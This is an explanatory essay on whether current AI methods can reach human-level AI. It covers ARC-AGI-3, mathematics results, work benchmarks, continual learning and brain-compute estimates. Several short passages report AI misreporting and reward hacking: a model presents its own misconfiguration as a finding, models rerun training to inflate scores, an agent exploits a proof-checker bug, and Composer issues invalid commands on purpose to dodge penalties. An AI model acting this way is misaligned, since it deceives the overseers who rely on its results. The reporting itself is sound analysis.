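Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, objects to what language models learn from. In a September 2025 interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, when it should learn what will happen. In his view, the model has no ground truth to learn from because nothing in the world contradicts it when it is wrong. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) add that human data cannot contain discoveries people have yet to make. Many researchers cite Sutton's earlier essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), as the case for scaling, so his objection does not come from a distrust of computation.

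Genewein and colleagues discuss a more specific version, which they call the abstraction barrier and credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People formed concepts such as force and causality slowly, by observing the world, proposing ideas and testing them. Language models receive these concepts ready-made in text. They may therefore be able to recombine human concepts quickly and with an enormous memory, but be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual quantity of text, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

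That is probably true, but the test is demanding. No person in 1650 could have arrived at general relativity either. It took generations of people with telescopes and laboratories, so a fair comparison would also give the model instruments and a few centuries' worth of experiments. The same report quotes a better-matched test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which is whether an AI system could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. Hassabis said in 2025 that it could not.

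Training methods have also moved towards what Sutton wants. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from the consequences of its actions, at least inside a computer, and Genewein and colleagues say that the stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. A model that attempts a proof and learns from whether a checker accepts it is no longer imitating anyone. But developers freeze the parameters before release, so Sutton's point that a system should keep learning throughout its life still stands. Another constraint is that someone has to test new concepts about the physical world by experiment, and chemical reactions and the growth of organisms don't speed up when computers do.

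### What one pass can compute

The last argument is mathematical. A transformer with 100 layers performs about 100 rounds of computation for each token it produces, however hard the question is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer working in a single pass, with realistic limits on its numerical precision, can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. This class contains whatever a circuit of fixed depth can compute if its gates can count and compare their inputs, and if its size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort. They almost certainly can't follow an arbitrary computer program through a long run, where each step needs the result of the step before. ("Almost certainly" because this rests on conjectures that most computer scientists believe and nobody has proved.)

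How much the limit matters depends on the problem. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps pairs of them 1,000 times. A network can track the cups in about ten rounds instead of 1,000 sequential steps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of swaps left to combine, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A deep model could do this in one pass, although any fixed depth fails once the list of swaps is long enough. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for running a general program.

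Writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do more computation in sequence, because each token it writes goes back into the input. The model can write down the state after step one, read it, compute step two, and so on. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 rounds of computation in sequence. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that if the number of written steps may grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include nearly all the problems people regard as practically computable.

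The theorem about single passes is sound, but it gives no reason to think that models that reason in writing have the same limit. The remaining question is whether training will find the algorithms that a transformer can represent. The theory is consistent with OpenAI's observation that Astra solves some problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor but still seems to have difficulty hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

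Some theoretical work also supports the optimistic view. Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal predictor that considers every computable process that might have produced the data it has seen. A process whose shortest program is K bits long starts with a weight of 2^−K, so simpler processes get more weight. As data arrive, the predictor shifts weight towards the processes that fit them. No computer can run this predictor exactly, but minimising prediction error over very varied data can be viewed as a rough, practical approximation to it, and adding planning would turn the predictor into a general agent. Genewein and colleagues find no fundamental theoretical obstacle on this route, though they call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Their caution is right, because an ideal predictor with unlimited computation is weak evidence about what networks can do with limited computation.

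### What researchers think

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. It published the results in March 2025, about six months after the first reasoning models were released. Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

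A year and a half later, Genewein and colleagues still describe a "relatively broad consensus" that today's standard approach is insufficient for human-level AI. Their report, from one of the companies trying hardest to build it, lists what the approach lacks: learning that continues after training, far longer working contexts, and robust decisions in interactive settings. They classify these as evolutions of the current approach because many researchers are already adding them to frontier models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. They think the current approach may evolve fairly smoothly to AGI and beyond, mostly by adding components, but they don't rule out that some problem will force a bigger change.

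One of the report's candidates for such a problem is that training text records what people did without everything they knew. Suppose a model learns from notes in which doctors prescribe a drug after looking at a scan that the notes leave out. When the model later writes a prescription of its own, it may treat that prescription as evidence that a scan showed the disease, although no scan exists. More text of the same kind doesn't fix this, because it leaves out the same information. Other candidates are that models invent facts and that hostile text can easily override their instructions. According to the report, newer models have improved on all of these problems to some degree, but it is unclear whether that will continue.

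The two judgements are compatible, because someone can believe that scaling alone will fail but that scaling plus three or four additions will succeed. The survey's wording doesn't distinguish that person from someone who thinks deep learning is a dead end. The survey is therefore better evidence against the view that scaling alone will be enough than for any of the five arguments.

### ARC-AGI-3

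The most direct recent test of the interpolation argument is ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small turn-based games that use neither language nor outside knowledge. Players aren't told the rules or the aim, so they must explore, guess what counts as winning, work out how the game responds and then plan a sequence of moves. People given no instructions solved all 135 games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the designers dropped or revised games that proved too hard, and that each remaining game was beaten independently by at least two people.

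The scoring rewards quick learning. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the testers divide a human baseline for each level by the number of actions the model used, then square the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

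| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

The scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 from OpenAI's launch post for Astra. Because of the squaring, a model could finish every game very inefficiently and still score below 1%. ARC Prize had expected models to solve games long before they solved them efficiently, but found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally uses about as many actions as a person. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used on average 52% fewer actions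 per level than the human baseline.

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same model with different software around it. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. In the other, the software keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the other. Much of the gap between the two top scores therefore comes from preserving earlier work, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage without this help. The 62.7% score is the fairer one for comparisons with other models.

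Chollet originally claimed that systems like these would fail on simple new problems that ordinary people can solve. On this evidence, that is no longer true. A defender of the claim could reply that developers can practise on the format because 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize's own reservation, that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, is stronger. A system can become very good at finding hidden rules in games that always have them, but that is little evidence of how it would perform where people disagree about the goal.

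### Mathematics

Mathematical results test a different combination of the arguments, because one false step in a proof's long chain of reasoning invalidates it, and the proof of an open problem can't be in the training text. The top tier of FrontierMath consists of research-level questions whose answers a program can check. OpenAI reports that Astra solves 97.6% of them, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5.

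AI has also helped make progress on open mathematical problems. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240. OpenAI then used Astra to help lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood unchanged for more than 80 years. Genewein and colleagues list further results from 2026. An OpenAI system proved that the equations for the flow of a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time. Another AI-assisted project proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a computer has checked the proof line by line. OpenAI also released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once, many in a form that computers can check.

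These results show that compounding errors are not a general barrier. They also rule out the version of the interpolation argument that says models only retrieve what they have read. They do not remove the abstraction barrier. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space. They place AI's achievements so far, including theorems, mostly on the first two levels. A shorter gap between primes, for example, is a new fact about an old concept. Nobody has yet credited an AI system with an idea comparable to calculus, but very few people have had one either, and the standard here is an educated adult.

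### Paid projects, office work and research

Results on ordinary work look very different. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in areas such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In mid-2026 the figure was still below 5%, according to HRD's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*. In November, Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

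An increase of that size within months is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling on the method. But the total is still less than half the projects, and these are relatively convenient ones. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could take over an entire profession.

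In a test closer to a job, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output by the criteria they would apply to a colleague. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would still have rejected every result or sent it back, so the 65% should not be read as the share of the work completed.

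When Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models can do. An able research assistant might also set the limit too low, but would probably wonder why a fifth of the answers were blank. When newer models arrived in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with those two and four others. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

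Epoch AI has also tested whether models can invent new ways of training language models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and compared their methods with a recent human invention, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The human method was published too late for either model to have read about it. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training down, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2%, effectively no improvement, according to the longer version of the report.

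Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models, which had probably read about the human invention during training, did better but still didn't fully match it, so implementing ideas seems to be a bottleneck as well as coming up with them.

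### Is the dividing line how easily results can be checked?

Models may succeed in mathematics but fail at a research assistant's job because they do well where someone can easily tell a good result from a bad one. This explanation is not among the five arguments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents now make progress on research tasks when success is easy to verify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions with no easy way to verify success. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. At Epoch AI, too, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement.

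One reason is that checks help at two stages. In training, they supply the reward for reinforcement learning. When the model answers, they catch errors and pick the best of several attempts. A good check therefore raises r, the share of errors repaired, in the table above. Without a check, the model must detect its own mistakes, and it often fails to in matters of taste. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course as a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it detected none of them itself.

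Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. The Remote Labor Index relies on human judges comparing designs and videos, with no automatic check at all, and scores there rose faster than almost anyone could have guessed from the first half of the year. Epoch AI's invention task, on the other hand, produced a numerical score, and the models still failed. A training run takes hours of computing, and its score varies by chance, so the check was slow, expensive and easy to fool. That last property matters a good deal. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. (Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.)

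Tasks that are hard to check also tend to depend on what a particular employer wants, on unwritten habits, and on experience from previous projects, which a model with frozen parameters doesn't keep. A new employee at Epoch AI would presumably fail some of the same tasks in the first week and pass them after six months. The results can't yet distinguish a lack of judgement from a lack of such experience.

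If the difficulty is mainly in checking models' work, the learning method itself is not at fault, and better graders and more human feedback should gradually reduce the problem. If Sutton and Lerchner are right, models should keep improving at well-defined work while their capacity for original judgement stays roughly the same. There are already forecasts to compare with the outcome. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse some data and write an article about the results. After two rounds of staff comments, the draft still had so many faults of style and accuracy that Ho would have preferred to start again. He gave a model a 5% chance of managing the task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by about the end of 2028.

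## Can AI systems learn on the job, and from as little data as people?

Researchers use the term "continual learning" for an AI system's ability to learn on the job, which means gaining lasting knowledge and skills after training without losing old ones. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage because it lacked this ability. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before release, so they give the model other ways to keep track of its work.

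### Why developers freeze the parameters

A developer's test results for a model apply only to the particular set of parameters tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) lists what accumulates around a released model, including benchmark reports, adversarial reviews, integration tests and outside approvals. It argues that the main drawback of an update is losing these, rather than paying for computing time. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning models also assume a single model that stays the same. A company usually serves many customers from the same parameters, so a false or malicious correction from one customer could affect all of them.

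Even without these concerns, an update can erase things the model already knew. Researchers first described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. It happens because the same parameters contribute to many different answers, so changing them to improve one answer also changes others.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, start from a simple approximation of this side effect. Suppose the model takes one small training step on a new example u. The log-probability of an old answer o then changes by about

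Δ(o, u) ≈ η · ∇log p(o) · ∇log p(u)

Here η is again the step size, and each gradient (∇) lists how fast the answer's log-probability changes as each parameter increases. The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (3, 1) for the old answer and (−2, 1) for the new one. The sum is −6 + 1 = −5. With η = 0.01, the old answer's log-probability falls by 0.05, making it about 5% less likely.

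One such step does little harm, and pretraining soon returns to the old material, which repairs the damage. When a developer trains only on new material, there are no later steps on the old material to move the parameters back.

Ren and colleagues distinguish two ways the damage builds up. In a collision, a few examples cause most of the damage, typically because the model was confident of one token and the training text contained another. In erosion, thousands of weak conflicts add up. Leaving out the most extreme examples reduced collisions, but erosion had to be treated by keeping the answer format of the new material separate from that of the old. Long training also made the models worse at learning anything further, because their final layer passed on less of the error signal. Restoring that layer brought back part of the lost ability to learn.

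Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using many paraphrases of each. They then measured forgetting with NaturalQuestions, a set of questions about other facts. When they trained all the parameters in the ordinary way, the model's score dropped by 89%.

This was a harsh test because the researchers mixed in no old material. Mixing it in, known as replay, is the most reliable remedy for forgetting currently available, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026). But the amount of old material to rehearse grows as the model learns more, so Lin and colleagues looked for an alternative.

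### Keeping everything in the context window

The simplest substitute for learning is to put all relevant material in the context window and leave the model's parameters unchanged. The model can use the exact text immediately, and it keeps everything it learned in training. But the material is lost when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to the amnesia of people who keep old memories but cannot form new ones.

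Models have become very good at finding things in long contexts. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. OpenAI reports that with eight such requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. An employee who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day would fill a million-token context in under two months.

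Finding a passage is easier than learning from it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested learning with series of related problems from six kinds of work. In one series, the model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. A model that works this out early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

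A strong model might do well without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

where r is the average score and r_max the highest possible one. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, had a gain of 25.4%. If it scored 0.40 without experience on a scale up to 1, that would mean 0.55 with it. Systems often clung to early mistakes despite feedback, and on a series of epidemiological studies they learned almost nothing. All of these models are older than Astra, and the test did not include any method that changes parameters.

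### Retrieval and written notes

Retrieval extends memory beyond the context window. The software cuts documents or past conversations into short passages and uses a small model to turn each into a vector. It converts each incoming question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar vectors and puts them in the context. This keeps the original wording indefinitely, but the model doesn't get anything the search misses, including connections between passages that look unrelated. In Asawa and colleagues' test, a retrieval system called Mem0 gave GPT-5.4 about the same gain as the full history did, 20.2% against 20.1%, at practically the same cost.

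An agent can also apply a stored lesson to a task it doesn't fit. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that repaired code and saved useful instructions. With one shared store, an instruction from one type of task sometimes harmed work on another. Separate stores for each type of task raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of trials, the improvement was smaller, and the shared store did slightly worse than never updating the memory.

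Another option is for the model to write its own notes. When the context window fills up, coding tools have traditionally had the model summarise the session and continue from the summary. Each summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Astra's notes in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, avoid this repeated compression, and earlier windows remain searchable for anything the notes missed.

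*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could write, revise and delete their own notes while working through a stream of grid puzzles like those in ARC-AGI.

| Model | Without notes | Best score with notes | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
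| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The notes helped every model at first, but by the end only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with them than without. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could already solve. When it wrote notes on all of them together, it still solved every one. When it revised the notes after each puzzle, its success rate fell to 53% by the tenth round. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop. The model merged lessons from different kinds of puzzle and dropped the conditions under which a rule applied.

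Keeping the raw records worked better, but they grow without limit. Notes still have one clear advantage over changed parameters, because people can read and correct notes, and a company can give them to the next model.

### Retraining on a schedule

Developers usually update parameters offline and for all users at once. They can train a new version on a great deal of new material and test it before release. Until then, the old version has no information about recent events except what is in its context.

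Cursor, a company that makes programming software, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's parameters, and tests the result. In a comparison with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

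Cursor updates its Composer model using data from user interactions, which is probably the closest thing to on-the-job learning in a widely used product, but it differs from how an employee learns. The data is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of interactions, so a single user's correction makes almost no difference. The model can also learn the wrong behavior. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

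### Changing only a few parameters

Other methods try to make an update safe by limiting what it can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large matrix of parameters W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With B and A only 32 numbers wide, the correction has about 131,000, or 3% as many. Because it is so small, it takes little compute to train and is easy to remove, but while it is in place it affects everything that passes through the matrix. In Lin and colleagues' trivia experiment, the score on other questions still fell by 71% with this kind of correction.

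Their own method fell by only 11% and learned the new facts equally well. It replaces part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, each holding a set of adjustable numbers. Every token consults only a few dozen slots per lookup. To decide which slots to change, the training program gives each one a score:

score = (slot's share of lookups in the new batch) × log[(B + 1)/(b + 1)]

B is the number of batches of ordinary text that the researchers checked, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. Suppose a slot receives 1% of the new lookups. If all 1,000 ordinary batches also used it, the slot probably supports general skills such as grammar, and its score is zero because the logarithm is zero. If only nine did, its score is 0.046. The program changes the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

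The original method needs a model that had memory layers from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them after pretraining and again finds little forgetting, whereas ordinary training of all parameters badly damaged mathematical reasoning. These results are encouraging, but they come from small models and factual questions. Nobody seems to have shown that the method can store a skill, such as judging which of a client's requests are urgent, or that it keeps working over millions of updates.

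Continual learning already works in narrower systems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower than with the alternatives, which included ordinary retraining and a separate model for each configuration. Such a system makes one kind of prediction, so its owner knows exactly which old abilities to protect, whereas nobody can list all the abilities that a general-purpose model needs to keep.

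### Learning while reading

Test-time training updates some of a model's parameters while it is in use, using the text it is reading as training data. The model predicts each part of the text, measures its error and adjusts those parameters before reading on. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon and colleagues applied this to a model with 3 billion parameters. The model benefited from longer texts about as much as a standard transformer, and ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse than the transformer at recalling specific details, presumably because it compresses what it reads instead of keeping every token available.

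Titans, a design that Google researchers published around the start of 2025, builds a similar process into the model. A small network M serves as memory and learns to return the value v when given the key k. Leaving out a momentum term, its parameters change with each token as follows:

M ← (1 − α)M − θ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

Surprising tokens produce large gradients, so they change the memory most. The factor (1 − α) makes old contents fade, which frees capacity. Nested learning, from some of the same researchers, generalises the idea by giving different parts of a model different update speeds. Fast parts can track the current text while slow ones retain what proves useful over longer periods.

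Published tests of these designs have mostly used models with at most a few billion parameters, and they measure language prediction and recall from long texts. The benchmark paper *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) argues that test-time training contributes to continual learning only if the useful changes carry over to later tasks. If the software resets the memory after each document, the method is an efficient kind of context window.

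### A child's supply of words

People also seem to learn from far less data. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition held yearly since 2023, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens amount to about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many.

For a model trained by standard methods on a hundred million words, or about 133 million tokens, the refitted scaling law gives a data penalty of about 2.2, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. On average, the model would give the correct next token less than an eighth of the probability it would give if trained on as much text as Chinchilla. However, the formula assumes that the model reads each text only once.

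Language models evidently don't need trillions of words to learn grammar. Entrants in the BabyLM challenge train models on either 10 million or 100 million words, and the organisers test grammar and basic language understanding, for example whether a model prefers "the cats sleep" to "the cats sleeps". In 2023 the winning design beat models trained on trillions of words on some of these tests, but it was trained on its small collection of text hundreds of times. In the 2024 challenge, scores rose with the computation spent on training. The tests provide little evidence about whether models could learn medicine or law from so little text, but people don't learn those subjects from 100 million words of childhood conversation either.

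One objection is that children receive much more than words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly two megabytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, similar to the text used for the largest language models. But much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak fluently, so the volume of visual data can't be the main explanation for how children learn language. Adding pictures has not yet helped much in BabyLM, where no entry in the 2024 image-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines. Vong and colleagues got a more hopeful result in 2024 when they trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a camera on one child's head. The network matched words to the right picture out of four about 62% of the time.

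Pretraining can instead be compared to hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, with a person's lifetime corresponding only to the learning that comes afterwards. This is partly right, since babies are born with working senses, drives and a brain organised for learning. But the human genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a pretrained network's knowledge. It contains about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of the largest Llama 3 model, and nobody inherits English vocabulary. Evolution can, however, pass on a good way of learning, which critics think AI lacks.

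Pretrained models can learn quickly in context, as Astra did in the games of ARC-AGI-3. What Astra works out this way is held in its context, separate from what its parameters learned slowly from vast amounts of text. Models still lack a dependable way to move knowledge from the context into the parameters.

### Was continual learning solved in 2026?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton, made the best-known case that this step is the main missing ingredient. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel compared relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student play until the first mistake and then leave, while the next student reads instructions about what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play that way, because the instructions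 leave out much of the skill. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that people can learn to operate existing robots remotely with very little training. He therefore thinks the hardware is good enough and that robotics mainly lacks a learner as good as a person.

Sutton goes further. In Patel's summary, he wants a new architecture that needs no special training phase.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in the summer of 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. *When Memories Get Good* explains how this could happen without a theoretical breakthrough. Newer models bring up irrelevant stored notes less often than earlier ones did, and models are getting better at using long contexts. The piece predicts that these trends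 will make ordinary note-taking quite useful as a form of continual learning during 2026 and 2027.

That forecast period is only half over, but coding agents now take notes as part of their work. Douglas's stronger prediction had not come true by early December 2026. In October, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) still found that agents "cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments".

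*Continual Learning Exam*, also from October, tests agents on realistic work. Its 120 tasks come from 89 professional roles, and each has five assignments that build on one another. Agents must pass each assignment to reach the next. They keep their notes and saved skills throughout, but their parameters stay fixed. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in the coding tool Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments even with feedback and a second attempt, and completed 23.3% of the tasks.

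Those scores are weaker evidence of poor learning than they may seem. An agent with a steady 75% chance of passing each assignment would complete about 24% of five-part tasks (0.75⁵), whether or not it learned anything. *Continual Learning Exam* also doesn't compare the agents with ones whose memory is wiped between tasks, so it can't separate what the agents learned from the ability they started with.

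*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI agents performed with and without experience of earlier tasks. Five agents were given series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. Each agent worked through a series twice, once keeping its sessions and files from earlier problems and once starting fresh on every problem. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. Experience clearly saved time, but most of the agents did not produce better finished work, which an employer would expect from a person after several similar projects.

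## How much computation would a human-level system need?

Running a trained system and training it take very different amounts of computation. Running compute is measured as a rate, in FLOP/s, because the system has to keep pace with its work. Training compute is measured as a total, in FLOP, because each model is trained once. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as much, according to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

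A language model needs about three times as many operations per token in training as in use (6N against 2N, where N is the number of parameters). Training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore took about as much computation as using it to process 4.2 trillion. A worker who produced ten tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 58,000 years to write that many. A person's first 20 years take only 20 times the computation that the same brain performs in one year.

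A developer with enough computing power to train a model can also run a great many copies of it. If a lack of computing power blocks human-level AI, it is therefore more likely to do so during training than when running the trained model.

### Counting the brain's signals

No human-level AI system exists yet, so researchers usually estimate the computation needed to run one by starting from the brain. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the most thorough such estimate for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He consulted more than 30 experts and gives the main calculation in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

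The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, cells that send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels to synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and makes each receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of the effect differs from synapse to synapse, much as parameters differ in an artificial network. Carlsmith multiplies three quantities:

| Quantity | Low | High |
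|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike through a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **Total FLOP/s** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

One FLOP is enough to add the synapse's strength to a running total in the receiving neuron. The figure of 100 allows for more complicated effects. The spike rates are lower than in many earlier estimates because most neurons seem to be silent most of the time.

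Carlsmith also allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which for 10¹¹ neurons again comes to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The upper figure assumes a model that follows the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane, a level of detail that Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

The calculation assumes that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate. Carlsmith calls learning a significant source of uncertainty, but thinks the computation it needs probably falls within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slower than spikes. The brain also uses hormones, gases and signals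 from non-neuronal cells. These may well matter for thought, but they tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes, so modelling them should add little to the total.

### Other routes to an estimate

Carlsmith compares this range with estimates from other starting points. The communication-based estimate also uses a count of spikes through synapses, but converts it to FLOP/s by comparison with supercomputers.

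| Starting point | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, from image-recognition networks | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| The brain's energy supply | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |

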